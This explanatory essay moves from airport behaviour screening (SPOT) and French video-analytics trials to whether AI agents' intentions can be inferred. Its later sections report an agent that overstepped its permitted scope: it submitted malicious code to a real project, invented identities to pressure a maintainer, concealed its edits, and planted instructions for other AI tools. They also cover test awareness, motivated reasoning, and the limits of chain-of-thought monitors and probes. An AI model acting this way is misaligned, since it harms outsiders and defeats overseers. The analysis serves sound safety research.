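The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, forged documents and undeclared currency. These arrests are poor evidence that officers could recognise an intention to attack a plane. Someone carrying drugs may well be nervous, but the same signs might not reveal a terrorist.

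Research on lying gave little support to the programme either. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people who judged deception from behaviour were right about 54 per cent of the time, the same as chance or slightly better. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to lying. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. Another found that people move their hands and legs less when they lie, although most people expect liars to move more.

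The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, objected that such studies had little to do with airports. A study it had commissioned, published in 2011, compared passengers chosen by SPOT with passengers chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether that meant someone with forged documents, someone with a serious prohibited or illegal item, or someone the police arrested.

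A random comparison is a good design in principle, because it shows how many such passengers officers would find without looking for any signs. GAO found several problems with how the study carried it out:

- Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have searched them less carefully.
- Passengers chosen by SPOT already had enough points for a referral, while those chosen at random usually started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group was more likely to reach the police and therefore to face arrest.
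- Some officers did not choose at random. At one airport they called out whatever numbers came to mind, and other airports excluded certain kinds of passengers.

The second problem probably exaggerated the difference in arrests, but it doesn't prove that SPOT was no better than chance. GAO concluded only that the study was inconclusive.

GAO also reanalysed the study's data on 41 signs and found that 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, but 20 were more common among the others on at least one measure. The records were too unreliable to show which signs worked, but there was no reason in them to trust the list as a whole. Officers also seemed to apply the list differently. Some made no referrals in two years, while others made as many as 26 per 160 hours worked. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret certain signs differently,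 and five said they had seen colleagues choose passengers by race, national origin or appearance.

GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the signs worked. In a 2017 follow-up review, GAO found that the TSA still had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on a revised list.

### Software watching cameras in France

A French law of 2023 allowed software to analyse security camera images at large events, including the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. The software could not identify people. It alerted an operator to a few kinds of event, such as someone entering a forbidden area, an abandoned object, a dense crowd or a fire.

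The software did activity recognition, not intention recognition, and left the operator to decide what the person was trying to do. The trial therefore tests the first stage of any system that would infer hostile intent from camera footage.

The fullest account is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of an evaluation committee that the law required. The table shows results from the Olympic Games for RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and SNCF, the national railway:

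| Operator and event | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts relevant to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, dense crowd | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |

The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas, but most of these correct alerts were no use to security staff. An alert counted as correct even if the person was a maintenance worker who was allowed to be there. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts about objects, 81 were for cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

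Some of the low false-alarm rates depended on the settings. Operators often set high thresholds for crowds so that alerts wouldn't interrupt their staff. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics.

In Cannes, the city used different software during the film festival and received 37,194 alerts. Staff checked 25,639 of them, and none required a visit to the scene. After the city adjusted the settings and chose better camera positions, the alerts at later events made more sense to staff. Officers went out for only one alert, at a Christmas market, which was for a blunt sword someone had won at a fairground stall.

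The software led to very few interventions. SNCF reported three during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas, and one during the Paralympics for an abandoned object. The Paris police reported one. The Comité d'évaluation attributed this partly to the exceptional number of police and staff, who would have noticed most problems anyway. It found the software more useful on a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols near the rowing venue. It judged the benefit limited but real, since an alert could prompt an operator to check a situation before it became dangerous.

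Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) then reviewed the law for the French Senate in *Rapport d'information*. According to the Senate's summary, all the organisations that used the software praised it, but the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning it. Dumortier (2026) points out in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that neither members of parliament nor the committee thought it had contributed significantly to security at the Games. A paper from the Assemblée nationale has since discussed using the experiment at the 2030 Winter Games.

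### The people nobody stopped

Both programmes recorded what happened to the people they flagged, but measuring how many threats were missed also requires examining the people who were not flagged. In France, staff would have had to watch the same video and compare what they saw with the alerts. Operators rarely did this, mostly for lack of time. The Comité d'évaluation had also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to test whether the software detected them.

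Staged events are a good way to test whether software can detect an abandoned bag, but they show little about whether anyone can recognise a bomber, because a member of staff who has been asked to leave a bag has no hostile intention to reveal. Laboratory studies of lying have a similar weakness. The researchers know who is lying, but usually because they told those participants to lie, and the participants have less to lose than a terrorist would.

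A random comparison avoids this problem because it uses real passengers, but it works only if the threat is common enough to appear in the sample. About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in two years. If 100 of them had intended to attack a plane, the American study's random sample of 71,589 passengers would have had only about a 1 in 180 chance of including at least one. The researchers had to count forged documents and arrests instead, and success in finding those may not carry over to finding attackers.

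Even when officers stop someone, they may never learn what the person intended. If a search finds nothing, the passenger may have been late for a flight or checking the security for a later attack. TSA officials told GAO that they had passed on 50 to 60 referrals to be investigated for possible links to terrorism, but that other agencies rarely, if ever, told them the outcome. Stopping someone early also ends the record of their behaviour before their goal becomes clear, as it does with network intruders.

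### Deterrence and layers of security

The Department of Homeland Security replied to GAO that SPOT was one layer of a larger system, and that removing it might weaken the others. It also said that officers were only trying to refer people for closer screening if they showed stress or fear, not to identify liars or terrorists. This is a reasonable defence of a high false-alarm rate, because a referral took 13 minutes on average and did much less harm than a wrongful arrest would. An X-ray machine also can't detect an attacker who isn't carrying anything illegal yet.

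But to be worth having as a layer of security, SPOT had to find more real threats than choosing passengers at random for extra screening, which would need no specialist officers. The TSA had no measures for comparing SPOT with other kinds of screening, so the department couldn't show that removing it would make passengers less safe.

Defenders of surveillance can also argue that it deters people. Someone who expects officers or software to notice them may stay at home and never appear in a record of alerts or arrests, so a programme could deter people even if it never catches anyone. Researchers could test this by comparing similar places with and without the programme. That might work for people crossing railway tracks, but attacks on planes are too rare. Random selection might also deter attackers, and they couldn't avoid it by learning to look calm.

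### What EU law forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't apply to systems that help a human assess whether someone is involved in criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

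Under this rule, the police could not use a program that rated the man at the gate as a likely burglar just because of his nationality and where he lives. The rule covers only AI systems, so it wouldn't stop human officers from scoring passengers with a checklist. The software in the French trial also seems to fall outside the rule, because it reports an event at a place and doesn't rate anyone's risk of offending.

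A program that estimated each passer-by's risk of committing burglary from their movements alone would be a harder case. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's behaviour and movements. The police's right to use such a program might therefore depend on whether trying a gate latch counts as a fact directly linked to a crime.

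## Whether an AI agent's intentions can be read from its actions

A company that runs an AI agent has much more evidence of its intentions than an airport officer who has less than 30 seconds to study someone's face. An AI agent is usually a large language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. The company can log every action. The model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, in text known as its chain of thought, and engineers can record its internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. Unlike someone observing a person, they can also go back to an earlier moment, change one fact and run the agent again.

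Intention recognition programs lack a complete list of candidate intentions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were finding out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, and were not after money or intellectual property. Geib and Goldman's small library of hackers' plans covers theft, vandalism and gathering information. A program using it might have recognised that the agents were gathering information, but not what the information was for.

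Monitoring an agent often doesn't require knowing its intention. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. "Intended" here refers to what the people in charge want, so a monitor can catch an unauthorised action by comparing it with a list of permissions. The agent's own intention matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide what to fix. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misread its task, but probably not for one that would have done the same thing had it understood.

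### What it would mean for a program to intend something

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that applies to people and programs alike. Suppose an agent chose action *a* over action *a′*, and *a* caused outcome *o*. The agent intended *o* if *a′* would have been at least as good for the agent with *o* guaranteed:

value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with *o* guaranteed

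In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 4 to Bob, so he gains 6 by setting the fire and 0 by doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't set the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew he would.

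When an agent has several reasons for acting, each may fail the test on its own. The full definition therefore tests a set of outcomes by treating them all as guaranteed together, and requires the smallest set that passes so that side effects don't count as intended.

The values in the formula depend on what the agent believes. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

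An observer usually can't see what a program believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a test that uses only behaviour. To test whether an agent intended an outcome, the observer guarantees that outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that this test agrees with their definition based on beliefs and values if the agent always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

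Researchers applied the test to programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. One program had trained only on such levels, and another had trained with coins in many places. On an ordinary level, both would run to the right and finish at the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of them, the first program ignored it and carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. The second stopped heading for the end.

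The test is harder to apply to a language model. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, now an old model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. This fits an intention to make the user say "banana". But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

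Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have identified the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence meant to guarantee an outcome also had a side effect. Such effects are hard to avoid when adding a sentence to a prompt, whereas a researcher can move a coin in a game without giving the player a hint.

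MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system pursues a given goal at all. They compare how well two models predict its behaviour. One assumes that it pursues the goal with some level of competence, which they choose to fit the behaviour as well as possible, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

goal-directedness = average log-probability if it pursues the goal − average log-probability if it acts at random

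Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-seeking model gives an average log-probability of −0.50 and the random model gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. The score measures evidence per choice, so the total evidence also depends on the number of choices. If the first mouse went towards the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, that record would be about 47 times as probable under the goal-seeking model as under the random one.

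A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign would separate the two cases. When the goal is unknown, their method searches a range of possible goals for the one that fits best, so somebody still has to choose the range.

The measure is based on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour. For someone who thinks a goal is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour, the score is a complete answer. Ward and colleagues' first definition requires more, because it depends on how the agent represents the world. They also cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using terms such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems. Someone who accepts this warning could still run both tests and report only what the program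 does under each condition.

### Actions, written reasoning and internal activity

Even a complete log of actions can't distinguish two agents that do the same thing for different reasons, but the agents' written reasoning can help. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight models, Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models and others from OpenAI. UK AISI gave each model 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of unrelated software. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did.

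| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the task, or harmful |
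| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe if judged by this one action, but their reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend), so their restraint may partly depend on that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described the results from its tools as fabricated, so its figure may also be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

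Other research supports monitoring an agent's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given this reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors given only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends checking the reasoning for "the intent to misbehave", but accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. However, a model's written reasoning may not determine its actions, and a harmful plan can come with harmless-looking text. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

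An agent's internal activity might reveal what its text leaves out. Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the network's activity. Goodfire found a clear signal that accompanies reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not want, and built probes to detect it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before a model that reviews the agent's work and another that investigates. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the bank's research system, which flags when an agent is about to do something risky. Such a warning predicts the agent's next action, which can be enough to block it without establishing what the agent was trying to achieve.

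Probes need labelled examples, however. People can label examples of cheating by checking whether the agent really solved the problem, but to label examples of an intention to deceive, they would have to rely on the agent's actions and written reasoning, so the probe could learn any mistakes they make. The three kinds of evidence are therefore less independent than they seem. Developers also can't count on always having them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

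### The agent that tried to deceive a maintainer

UK AISI ran the 100 simulated challenges because models in an earlier test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In that test, in July 2026, UK AISI was checking whether several models could break into a simulated network and find protected data. It had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

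In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

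The fake identities are strong evidence of an intention to mislead, because they served no purpose unless someone believed in them. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intended to get the code approved if guaranteed approval would have made the fake identities unnecessary, which seems very likely. It is less clear whom the agent intended to mislead. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and described them as simulated parts of the exercise. If it had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones, it was in a similar position to Louis. Its attempt to hide what it had done doesn't rule this out, since a player in a simulated exercise would also hide its actions from simulated defenders.

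Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by going back to a point just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier steps that the agent was working from, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the agent continue from there, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked the agent about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

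After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be outside the task and harm a real person. But when it went on with the task, it continued the attack or prepared one in every run, even with all 16 additions. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish that the agent was acting on the correct belief at the time. A direct question draws attention to the maintainer, whereas an agent absorbed in a task may never consider that question. In many of the runs in which models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step, it became more likely as the task went on to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

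Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for that answer. It often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects contain one too. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let the agent finish its task affects how it treats the evidence. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the maintainer really was a person, so a model that reached the right answer had plenty of valid reasons to give and less need of invalid ones.

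Another explanation is that the agent was following instructions. UK AISI had told it to solve the challenge and had not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that there was no solution within the permitted scope, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 additions, the agent continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore had much more effect than information about who would be harmed.

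An agent that follows instructions can still act intentionally, though. GPT-4 tried to make the user say "banana" only because researchers had told it to, yet it passed the test for intending this. Similarly, a burglar hired to break into a house still intends to break in. UK AISI gave the agent its goal, and the agent found that it could use deception to achieve it.

Nothing in these experiments suggests that the agent was trying to harm a real person. It attacked whether its information pointed to a real maintainer or left the matter open, so it did not attack because the maintainer was real. In this it resembles the man who keeps pumping poisoned water because he is paid to, and who knows about the deaths but doesn't intend them. It is uncertain whether the agent "knew" about the harm in the same sense. Its answers to questions suggest that it did, but its reasoning during the task often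 suggests that it didn't.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training caused this split, by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete a task. They had no access to details of the training, so they couldn't test this. They also had to rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. If they are right, a model's statement that its target is simulated may show only that the model needs that conclusion to continue.
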